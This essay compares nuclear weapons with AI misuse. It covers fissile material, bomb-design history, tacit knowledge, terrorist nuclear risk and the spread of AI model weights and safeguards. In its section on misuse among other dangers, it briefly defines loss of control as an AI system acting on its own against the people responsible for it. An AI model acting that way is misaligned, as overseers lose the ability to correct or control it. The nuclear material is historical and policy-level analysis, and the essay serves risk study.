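# Nuclear weapons as a comparison for AI misuse: how each is acquired, kept, spread and used

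## The comparison and the argument built on it

People who discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with nuclear weapons. One reason is to warn about misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. They usually begin with scale. A nuclear weapon can kill a very large number of people, and some researchers and officials think AI could help someone do comparable damage. But only a handful of states have nuclear weapons, while almost anyone with an internet connection can use an AI model. If people can use AI to cause harm on that scale, far more of them could seemingly do it than ever before. Whether that follows depends on how people obtain each technology, what it costs to keep, how it spreads and who can use it.

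### A warhead and a file

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms by neutrons. A reactor controls the chain reaction to generate electricity, while a weapon releases the energy all at once, as *Fissile Material Basics*, a primer from the American research institute IEER, explains. Every nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only a little of the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment raises the proportion. *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says reactor fuel is generally enriched to about 5 per cent and weapons uranium to about 93 per cent. Plutonium, for practical purposes, does not occur in nature. Reactors produce it in their fuel, and it must be separated from the spent fuel by reprocessing. A weapon also requires a working design, the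 equipment and people to build it, and a means of delivery, normally a missile or an aircraft. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), describes obtaining the material, by production or theft, as a necessary but technically challenging step for both states and terrorist groups.

The AI models discussed here are those behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. To train a model, a developer runs software on thousands of specialised chips. The software processes an enormous amount of text and other data, gradually adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts the data well. The developer then trains the model further to make it useful for particular tasks and to shape how it answers. The final numbers are called the model's weights. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Compute is the computing power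 needed to train and run a model, and a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.

The developer can then keep the weights on its own computers and let customers use the model over the internet, in which case the model is hosted. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. The choice matters a good deal for misuse because a host can add safeguards, which are measures to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that if one fails, others may still work. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can no longer monitor how that person uses them or take them back.

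Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear weapons and AI are alike in how they are made. Both depend on finite physical inputs that few possess: centrifuges or reprocessing plants for a bomb, advanced chips for a model. When they wrote, the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's compute. The likeness ends once a frontier model has been made, because the model is a file whose copies work as well as the original, while a warhead is an object that somebody has to guard and move.

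Klyman and Piliero put more weight on another difference. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and US civil nuclear agreements with nearly fifty countries aim to keep power programs from doing either. No comparable line divides peaceful AI from harmful AI, since a system that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Klyman and Piliero draw the nuclear line rather too sharply. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that a country that can enrich uranium at all, even for peaceful ends, can usually produce enough for a weapon within months, although inspectors can still look for a centrifuge plant.

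### Misuse among the other dangers

People compare AI to nuclear weapons when discussing several dangers, of which misuse is only one. According to summaries in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. Malfunctions include accidents, where a system fails to do what its users wanted, and loss of control, where an AI system acts on its own against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Arms races, in which states or companies hurry and take less care because a rival might get there first, can contribute to risks in more than one of these categories.

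Writers on AI accidents look to the regulation of nuclear power stations, and writers on races to develop AI look to the Cold War. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and officials regularly compare the possible arrival of superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, to the invention of the atomic bomb. They hope to learn from the Manhattan Project, the brief American monopoly on nuclear weapons and the theory of deterrence. None of these comparisons is directly about who could use an AI model to hurt people.

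It is especially important to distinguish misuse from loss of control. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, begins his discussion of misuse in *The Adolescence of Technology* by supposing that the problem of AI acting on its own has been solved. The models do what people want, and individuals and organisations all over the world can rent them. Amodei thinks misuse becomes most worrying in this situation, and his reasoning is sound, because a model that always obeys its user would also obey a murderer. States can misuse AI too, but the worry about how many actors could do so is chiefly about non-state actors, people or groups that do not act for a government, such as criminal gangs, terrorist groups and lone attackers.

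### Who draws the comparison, and why

Gibbons wrote in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026) that analysts had likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, and that the nuclear analogy appeared to have prevailed over the others. She called it "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debates and media accounts. She supports this with prominent examples rather than a count. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2".

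In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk went further, as Klyman and Piliero recount, and rated the risk from AI "significantly higher" than that from nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* reports that Bill Gates described both technologies in 2019 as both promising and dangerous, and lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who want an international agency for AI on the nuclear model. In an interview for Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China is "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". In September 2026 the BBC played a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders on the dangers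 of AI. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, summed up the senator's view in *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026) as AI being more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and found it no more credible than the reassurances from company heads that the BBC played alongside it.

These people use the comparison to make different points. Wright and Amodei were talking about competition between states, while the 2023 signatories named extinction without saying how it might happen. They all want to convey size and urgency, and nuclear war is a catastrophe that audiences already take seriously. People proposing policies especially like the comparison because it also gives them existing institutions and treaties to draw on. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) is a podcast episode about why AI's leading figures make the comparison so often.

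Some specialists in nuclear security object to the comparison. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's centre for international security (CISAC), argues that equating AI with the sudden and extreme effects of a nuclear attack invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. Gibbons makes a narrower point that matters more for misuse. The head of an AI company who releases a model is not launching an attack, and any harm comes later, when other people use the model maliciously. She quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve.

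### What researchers have done with it

The fullest survey of the academic literature is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) by Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University. She searched two large scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, using keywords that paired AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". She then read titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She selected 43 works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing treaties to cover military AI.

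Hatz sorts them by the problem they address:

- the early development of a transformative technology, with studies of the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb, when the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their results secret;
- international security and strategy, including deterrence and races between rivals;
- international institutions and agreements;
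- domestic safety regulation, where the model is usually the oversight of nuclear power stations.

Misuse by non-state actors has no heading of its own and comes up mainly under security and strategy, in proposals to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors" by controlling chips and guarding weights. Hatz notes that one group of these researchers admits that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

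Critics commonly say that the two technologies differ too much for the analogy to be useful. Hatz replies that writers use it in three ways that don't require a close similarity. First, it provides concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff in which rivals hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. Second, it provides cautionary tales, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected because it saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance. Third, it widens the range of policies that people will discuss, since statesmen once seriously considered handing the bomb to an international body.

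This defence is fair, but the survey admits only works with a nuclear case and a recommendation, so it will tend to collect authors who found the nuclear record worth studying. The defence also does not apply to the warning about misuse. A concept borrowed from deterrence theory can be useful even if AI and nuclear weapons have little in common, but the warning depends on the differences between them. If those differences are smaller than people suppose, or lie elsewhere, the warning loses its support.

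### Joy's essay and the reply to it

The argument predates today's AI models. In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in the magazine *Wired*. The essay compares genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building devices at the scale of molecules) with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century (Joy, 2000). Building a nuclear weapon had required, "at least for a time", closely protected information and raw materials so rare that they were effectively unavailable. Biological and chemical weapons programmes had also tended to be large. Joy thought the new technologies would need neither big facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone" would be enough to use them, so individuals and small groups would be able to cause destruction on a scale previously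 limited to states. Unlike uranium, ideas don't need to be mined or refined, and people can copy them freely. Amodei opens his own argument about misuse by quoting the essay's central passage.

Joy had further reasons for thinking the old controls would fail. Governments had developed nuclear technology in their own laboratories and could keep results secret for a while, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit. Nuclear tests could also be detected by their radioactivity. He worried most that the new technologies could replicate themselves, so that one machine could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up certain lines of research altogether, and cited the American abandonment of biological weapons as a precedent. By his account, the government realised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create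 and that others could then duplicate them easily. That pattern fits the weights of an AI model better than it fits anything in the nuclear case.

The best-known answer to Joy came from John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accused him of tunnel vision, meaning that he predicted the future from a technology alone and ignored everything around it. They cited failed predictions about nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer foresaw homes and family rockets running on uranium-235, and as late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, when the actual figure was about 100. Cost, politics, protest and engineering problems had limited the use of nuclear power, and they observed that the same kind of resistance had recently halted genetically modified food. They also denied that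 replication could continue without limit, because anything that copies itself depends on suitable surroundings, which people can organise to change. They argued that new technologies call for new institutions, and that overstating the threat erodes civil liberties.

Parts of the reply are now out of date. Brown and Duguid thought that machines capable of chatty conversation, which are now common, were a long way off, and that computer science was nearly as far as ever from the common sense and language of a five-year-old. They were also mostly not writing about misuse, because they read Joy as worrying less about malicious people than about technology escaping control altogether. They readily granted that people might do "savage things" to one another with the new tools, but doubted that this would finish off humanity. An attack that killed a million people would be consistent with everything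 they wrote. Their insistence on considering a technology's surroundings still applies. Somebody who knows how to do a thing also needs materials, equipment, helpers and time, and has to escape the notice of people who would stop it, all of which Joy's phrase "knowledge alone" leaves out.

### The argument in five premises

Put into steps, the argument that people now build on the comparison runs as follows.

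1. Nuclear weapons are hard to obtain, because fissile material is scarce.
2. AI capability spreads fast and gets cheaper.
3. Nuclear weapons are costly to keep, and AI models are not.
4. Very many people can use AI.
5. People can turn access to AI into large-scale harm.

Therefore, more people could cause such harm.

The claim about scarcity concerns the acquisition barrier, which is the money, material, skill and time someone needs to obtain a weapon or capability for the first time. The claim about speed concerns diffusion, the spread of a capability to more holders by any route. Proliferation is a narrower term for spread to holders whom others want to keep from having the weapon or capability. Whether AI is getting cheaper depends on which price is meant, because the newest frontier model may cost more to train than the last one while the price of a fixed capability falls. A fixed capability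 is a set level of ability, such as guiding a novice through a dangerous task, that stays dangerous however far the frontier moves.

The maintenance burden is the effort of keeping a weapon or a model working, guarded and usable after acquiring it. Someone could overcome the acquisition barrier and still fail to maintain what they acquired. Accessibility is the number of people who can use a capability now, given the money, skill and permission it requires. It can differ from diffusion. For example, a hosted model may have one holder and many millions of users, and the holder can refuse access to any of them.

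Without the step from access to harm, the argument's other premises show only that AI is easier to get than a nuclear weapon, which is also true of harmless products. Two terms help in testing this step. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the other means available, such as a search engine or a textbook. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. If a dangerous task depends heavily on tacit knowledge, a model that can only repeat the literature may provide little uplift, while one that can help a beginner correct mistakes may provide a lot.

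The words "such harm" in the conclusion are also ambiguous. Gibbons lists what experts fear from ill-intentioned users: biological weapons, cyberattacks on vital infrastructure, market manipulation, and the spread of false information. A pandemic could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon or more, but market manipulation could not. Read strictly, the argument holds only if AI puts deaths on a nuclear scale within reach of many people. Read loosely, it requires only serious and widespread damage, which is easier to establish but makes the nuclear comparison less important to the argument. On either reading, the conclusion is about people's ability to do such harm, not how many of them would ever try.

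## What it takes to obtain a nuclear weapon

The first premise of the argument is that nuclear weapons are hard to obtain because fissile material is scarce. Hardly anyone disputes that they are hard to obtain, since nine states have them and no terrorist group or criminal gang ever has. It is less certain that scarce material is the reason, because building a bomb also takes knowledge, money and an organisation that can see the work through. If material is the obstacle, the barrier will last as long as governments can guard their stocks and watch each other's factories. But the barrier has presumably been weakening since 1945 if it depends on knowledge instead, and in that case the contrast with AI is smaller than it looks.

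### What the Manhattan Project paid for

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 prices. The figures come from *Atomic Audit*, a study of American nuclear spending edited by Stephen Schwartz. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks them down.

| Item | Cost to end of 1945 ($ million, prices of the time) | Share of total |
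|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (enriched uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the two sites that made fissile material, while Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, got 4 per cent. Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard, told Canadian parliamentarians that making the material took over 90 per cent of the work and the money, according to testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca. Adding the heavy water plants and special operating materials to the two sites brings the share of spending to about that figure.

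The total is too high an estimate of what a bomb costs. Nobody knew in 1942 which way of enriching uranium would work best, so the project built three kinds of enrichment plant at Oak Ridge as well as the plutonium works at Hanford. A country that started later could choose one method. The sum was also not enormous by wartime standards. In the same 1996 prices, the United States spent $24 billion on small arms, excluding ammunition, and $64 billion on tanks. A government that badly wants a bomb can find money on that scale, but a terrorist group can't.

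Cost is also a poor measure of difficulty. A step that takes 4 per cent of the budget could still be the one where most people fail, and the Manhattan Project employed some of the best physicists in the world to complete it. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory tested whether less distinguished people could do the same.

### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested a bomb in 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", meaning any country that might be next. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons for the government, set out to learn how hard it would be for a newcomer to design one. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government records declassified, has published redacted versions of the laboratory's reports.

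In the spring of 1964 the laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that a small nation could build in small numbers and that would make a real difference to its foreign relations. They could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help, but they had to avoid classified information. They communicated with their oversight committee only in writing, because the managers feared that a facial expression might reveal something.

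The work took nearly three years, although the laboratory had expected it to take one. The physicists had chosen the harder of the two kinds of bomb that the Americans used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and a critique of the experiment pointed out that a real government might have preferred quick results. The design underwent its "hypothetical test" in April 1967. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, later told the physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the one at Hiroshima. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

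This result weakens the case for counting secrecy as a large part of the barrier, as Joy did when he listed closely protected information alongside rare raw materials. The success may have depended partly on the people and the place. When someone at a later briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory chose its staff strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. A state could recruit comparable physicists fairly easily, but a terrorist group would find it harder. The group would also lack Livermore's library and computers, and three salaried years to work without being hunted.

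The more serious limit is that the physicists never built anything. In *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) argues that designing a bomb on paper is nothing compared with producing the material, making the parts and assembling the device, "all the while not killing yourself in the process". The laboratory's own costing supports him, with plutonium as the major expense at about $60 million for the plants and $10 million a year to run them with several hundred employees. Dobson and Selden were allowed to assume that their country had all this.

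### Skill that blueprints leave out

The experiment also could not test whether a team that had only read about the practical work could do it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi doubted it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they drew on the history of weapons programmes and on interviews with designers to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making a bomb. They thought that if designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who tried again would have to reinvent them, even if they had the documents.

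MacKenzie and Spinardi's best evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Soviet designers set out to reproduce it. They were among the most sophisticated physicists in Europe and had Stalin's full backing, yet they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The British also took longer, although several of them had worked on the original. In their newspaper account of the research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi add that the Americans had also underestimated the task at the start. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy,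 but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

During those four years the Soviet Union was also building a plutonium industry amid the ruins of the war, so nobody can say how much of the delay came from missing skill. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) describes better evidence from the United States. When Livermore opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything that Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. One of them left the tower that held the device standing. Livermore was trying a different approach from Los Alamos, which made failure more likely, but its staff were well trained and had the full support of a nuclear state.

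Dennis thinks a lack of skill causes a programme more early failures, expense and delay, but probably won't stop it outright. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that nothing in their research rules out people who are willing to take short cuts building a crude device fairly quickly, and they thought South Africa had to some extent done this. Tacit knowledge can also stop being tacit. Dennis's example is PCR, a technique for copying DNA, which at first worked only for the one technician in each laboratory who had the knack. Laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

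One of Dennis's cases suggests that a state can have both a design and the material and still be some way from a bomb. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two. Dennis thinks this hardly sped Pakistan up, since its engineers still had to learn how to build the weapon. But Pakistan may have wanted something better than two crude copies, and a group willing to accept a cruder weapon might have built one sooner.

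### Programmes that defeated themselves

Learning by doing takes years of cooperation among many scientists, engineers and technicians, and some governments are very bad at arranging it. The political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks this explains most of the delays and failures in nuclear weapons projects since 1970. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), he counted seven countries that had started dedicated weapons projects before that year. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, three succeeded, taking about 17 years, six failed, and Iran's case was still open when he wrote. Nuclear technology spread and became more familiar over the same period, so later projects should have gone faster if technology had been the main obstacle.

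His explanation is how the programmes were managed. The early ones, even Stalin's, left physicists a good deal of professional freedom, whereas most later ones were run by rulers who relied on greed and fear. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the project in the mid-1980s. In 1987 he asked the head of the centrifuge team how long it would take to get the first machine running. The man thought it would take two years but said one because he was frightened, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The machine broke on its first run. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium.

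Libya instead bought everything that A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology, had to sell. After Libya gave up in 2003, inspectors found much of it still in the original packing crates. A Carnegie Endowment review (2013) of Hymans's book lists Yugoslavia and Argentina as further cases of programmes without a realistic plan. Argentina's president, Juan Perón, had put an Austrian physicist whom Hymans calls "part con man and part madman" in charge of his programme.

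Seventeen countries is a small sample for a theory, and bad management was not the only thing that set the late starters apart from the early ones. They also faced export controls, sabotage and sometimes bombing. Hymans replies that export controls were weak until the 1990s, about twenty years after the slowdown began, and that Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 spurred Saddam to begin a dedicated weapons project. His point about timing is good. But bad management is easier to spot in a programme that has already failed, and Hymans concedes that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure.

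A state must be able to pay for a nuclear weapons program, but that ability doesn't predict success very well. Oil-rich Iraq and Libya spent heavily for decades without obtaining a weapon, while China built a bomb in the years around a famine.

### Centrifuges within reach of most states

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the US State Department, most directly challenges the premise that making fissile material is beyond most countries. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined how twenty countries developed the gas centrifuge, the machine that most recent proliferators have used to enrich uranium. He also used previously secret American and British government studies, and concluded that nearly all states could now make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his count of 14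 countries that made one with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Centrifuges have become easier for states to make because their general industrial ability has kept growing, while the technology has not advanced since the 1960s.

Kemp adds that a secret centrifuge programme is enormously difficult to detect. That weakens the reassurance that inspectors can always look for the plant.

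If he is right, scarcity of material explains rather little about states. Kemp agrees with Hymans that one hard part remains. A state must know how to run a research and development programme, he told MIT News' *3 Questions*, and Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not. He thinks this will hold back only a small subset of future proliferators, whereas Hymans treats it as the main explanation. Kemp attributes the small number of nuclear states mostly to choice. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges but never went on to build weapons, and he says most countries with the ability have stopped short in the same way, because they value their ties with the rest of the world or face no threat that would justify a bomb.

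The two accounts are more compatible than their emphases suggest, because Kemp counted countries that had developed an enrichment machine, while Hymans counted countries that were trying to build a weapon. A country that has the machine still has to build a large enrichment plant, run it reliably, and then make the weapon itself. Kemp's evidence also covers only governments. A developing country can master the technology with a modest team of engineers working for years on its own territory, but that is still far beyond what a few dozen people in hiding could do.

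### What a group could do with stolen material

Bunn doesn't think such people could produce fissile material either, and said in his Canadian testimony that this was well beyond any plausible terrorist group. He worries about theft, because a group that stole the material could skip producing it, which took nearly all the money spent on the Manhattan Project. In *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, Wier and Bunn (2006) reviewed the physics and the public facts about nuclear weapons. They called a nuclear attack perhaps one of the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt. But if a highly capable group had a stolen bomb, or enough material to make one, they saw "few grounds for confidence" that it would fail to use it.

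The weapon they have in mind is crude, unsafe and unreliable, and no state would want it in its arsenal. Nearly all the evidence about tacit knowledge concerns states that wanted reliable weapons, so it may apply less to a bomb of this kind. Bunn says that repeated government studies, in the United States and elsewhere, have found a crude terrorist bomb plausible. Selden, looking back on the Nth Country Experiment after the attacks of 11 September 2001, also thought that a terrorist group could build one if its members were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

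The political scientist John Mueller has long argued that this fear is overblown. In the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Proliferation* (2022), he considers how a group might get a bomb. A friendly government could supply one, but investigators might trace it back, and the group might use it somewhere the donor did not intend, even against the donor itself. Thieves could take a finished weapon, but nuclear states guard them closely and fit most of them with safety devices that are hard to defeat. The remaining route, which most analysts consider the most likely, is to build one from stolen material. Mueller quotes the Gilmore Commission, an official American advisory panel, which spoke in 1999 of "Herculean challenges". The work takes many steps, and a mistake in any one may mean no nuclear explosion. He also cites physicists who think a non-state group could hardly manage it, and he calls the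 likelihood "vanishingly low".

A long chain of steps does produce very small numbers. If a group has a one-in-three chance at each of twenty steps, its chance of completing them all is one in 3.5 billion. With even odds at each step, it is about one in a million, so a modest change in a guess changes the result more than three-thousandfold. The multiplication also treats the steps as independent, but a group that has completed the first ten is probably much more competent than average and should have better chances at the eleventh. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that published estimates of the risk differ by a factor of up to about a billion, with one of Mueller's the lowest. They concluded that numerical estimates of this risk mislead, and that models are more useful for showing where experts disagree.

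Bunn and Mueller disagree less than it seems. Mueller estimates the chance that a group starting with nothing will succeed at every step, while Bunn and Wier ask what would happen if it already had the nuclear material. Someone could think the first chance is tiny and still worry about the second, and Bunn more or less does, since he also describes the overall probability as low. They disagree about whether a group could complete the steps after the theft. Mueller relies on physicists who think it hardly could, and Bunn on government studies that found it plausible. Only a few governments have access to those studies in full, so outsiders can't easily settle the dispute.

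### Attempts and thefts

Russia Matters' *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism* names only three groups or sets of groups known to have sought nuclear weapons: al-Qaeda, terrorist groups from the North Caucasus, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Aum made the nerve agent sarin and released it on commuters in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it did not obtain a nuclear weapon.

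Al-Qaeda made a serious effort to get a nuclear weapon. Bunn (2021) writes in *Twenty years after 9/11, terrorists could still go nuclear* that the programme reported directly to Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy, and got as far as crude but sensible tests with conventional explosives in the Afghan desert. Weeks before the September 2001 attacks, the two leaders met two senior Pakistani nuclear scientists to discuss how to get a weapon. The programme produced no bomb, even though it had leadership, a sanctuary and some technical sense.

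Mueller reads this history as groups exploring the options and finding them hopeless. It does show that obtaining a nuclear weapon is hard. But it is much weaker evidence on Bunn and Wier's question of how hard it would be to build a bomb once a group had the material, because none of these groups is known to have had enough material.

Past forecasts offer another check, though a weak one. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar asked experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and their average answer was 29.2 per cent. Nearly four-fifths of them thought terrorists were more likely than a state to carry one out. HSToday notes that Bunn's mathematical model of nuclear terrorism, published the next year, happened to give 29 per cent too. No attack occurred, but an event with a 29 per cent chance fails to happen about seven times in ten, so this is only mild evidence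 against the experts' estimates and much stronger evidence against commentators who had treated an attack as close to certain.

Thefts of material matter more than forecasts because the disagreement depends on them. Police in Europe once found stolen uranium or plutonium in parked cars and on aeroplane luggage racks. According to Bunn, by September 2021 there had been no major seizure for a decade, and more than half of the countries that had ever had such material had got rid of it. Seizures reveal only the smugglers who were caught, but a real fall in theft is the most likely explanation, because there are fewer places to steal from and security is better at those that remain.

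### What stops a state and what stops a group

Producing the material is an engineering project for a government, and Kemp's evidence suggests that most could complete it if they tried. The main obstacles are that governments don't want a bomb badly enough to accept the consequences, and that some governments that do want one can't manage the programme. Secret knowledge matters little, though a lack of skill makes the programme slower and more expensive.

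The main obstacle for a terrorist group or a criminal gang is getting the fissile material. Bunn and Mueller agree that such a group cannot make its own, so it would have to steal some. Only after a successful theft would its skill, discipline and money decide the outcome. The group might still fail for lack of these, as Iraq did, but governments would be unwise to rely on that.

The misuse argument is chiefly about non-state actors, and fissile material is hard for them to get because they can't make it and its owners guard it. The material itself is plentiful. The United States alone produced 745.3 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 103.5 tonnes of plutonium for its weapons, according to NTI, and a bomb takes kilograms.

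Governments have to keep guarding nuclear sites. Bunn thinks the biggest threat comes from people who work at them, and he wrote in 2021 that security improvements had slowed since a series of international summits ended in 2016. Stephen Flynn, who led a National Academies committee on nuclear terrorism, told Northeastern University that the American public had largely stopped thinking about the problem and that the people with the skills to manage it were getting old.

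## How nuclear weapons spread, and how AI capability spreads

The second premise of the argument is that AI capability spreads fast and gets cheaper. Some writers think the nuclear comparison fails on this point. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) accepts that both technologies could cause irreversible catastrophe, but says the key difference is how fast they spread, since models spread cheaply once somebody has released the weights. The premise supports the argument only if nuclear weapons spread slowly for reasons that don't apply to AI, and if AI is spreading quickly at the level of ability that matters for misuse, which may be well below the frontier.

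Diffusion and proliferation are nearly the same thing in the nuclear case, because the states with nuclear weapons have mostly wanted nobody else to have them. But AI companies make money from diffusion. Few would object to a hospital subscribing to a hosted model, but it is proliferation if a gang that wants to hold the hospital's records to ransom gets the same capability. Keeping the model from the gang may require keeping it from the hospital as well.

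### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out adoption-capacity theory, which holds that who adopts a military innovation depends on money and organisation. The financial demands depend on what each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes most of what goes into it. The organisational demands depend on how much an armed force would have to change the way it recruits, trains and fights. Rich states adopt innovations that are expensive but fit existing habits. If an innovation is cheap but disrupts those habits, the organisations that adopt it are the ones flexible enough to change, which are often young. A state that can't adopt an innovation may ally itself with one that has, look for a countermeasure, or stay out of the competition.

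Horowitz classes nuclear weapons as an expensive innovation that requires fairly little reorganisation, because a government could give the bomb to the air force it already had. Iraq and Libya had plenty of money but failed to build the bomb, which suggests that building it takes more organisation than Horowitz's classification implies, even if adding it to an arsenal takes little. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both money and reorganisation, and very few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had long-established ways of fighting, did not adopt it, while younger groups did.

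Under this theory, AI models look more like suicide bombing than like nuclear weapons. Civilian companies have already paid to develop them, so few people lack the money to use one. An army or an old criminal organisation may take years to work out what to do with them, while a lone attacker or a new gang has no established routines to change. If the theory applies to AI, some of the people whom governments most want to keep from dangerous AI would be among the quickest to adopt it. The theory rests on only a handful of cases, though. It also mainly explains who is able to adopt an innovation, and most of the states that were able to adopt nuclear weapons didn't.

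### The nuclear states that never appeared

Eight decades after the first test, nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads work on nuclear weapons at Longview Philanthropy, points out in the magazine Asterisk that jet engines, microwave ovens, radar and electronic computers date from the same decade as nuclear weapons and have spread worldwide.

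Forecasters expected nuclear weapons to do the same. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by the middle of 1953, but the Soviets tested one within months. After that, most forecasts overestimated how quickly the bomb would spread. Robichaud cites the scholar Moeed Yusuf, who reviewed forecasts made between 1949 and 1964 and found that an overwhelming majority treated further spread as inevitable. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s.

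Kennedy took this from a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. McNamara named eight states that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He expected many more to follow as the cost fell, perhaps by a factor of two to five. Of the eight, only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973. India tested a device the following year, and South Africa later built six warheads and dismantled them. Half of the states he named therefore eventually succeeded, but far fewer others followed than he expected.

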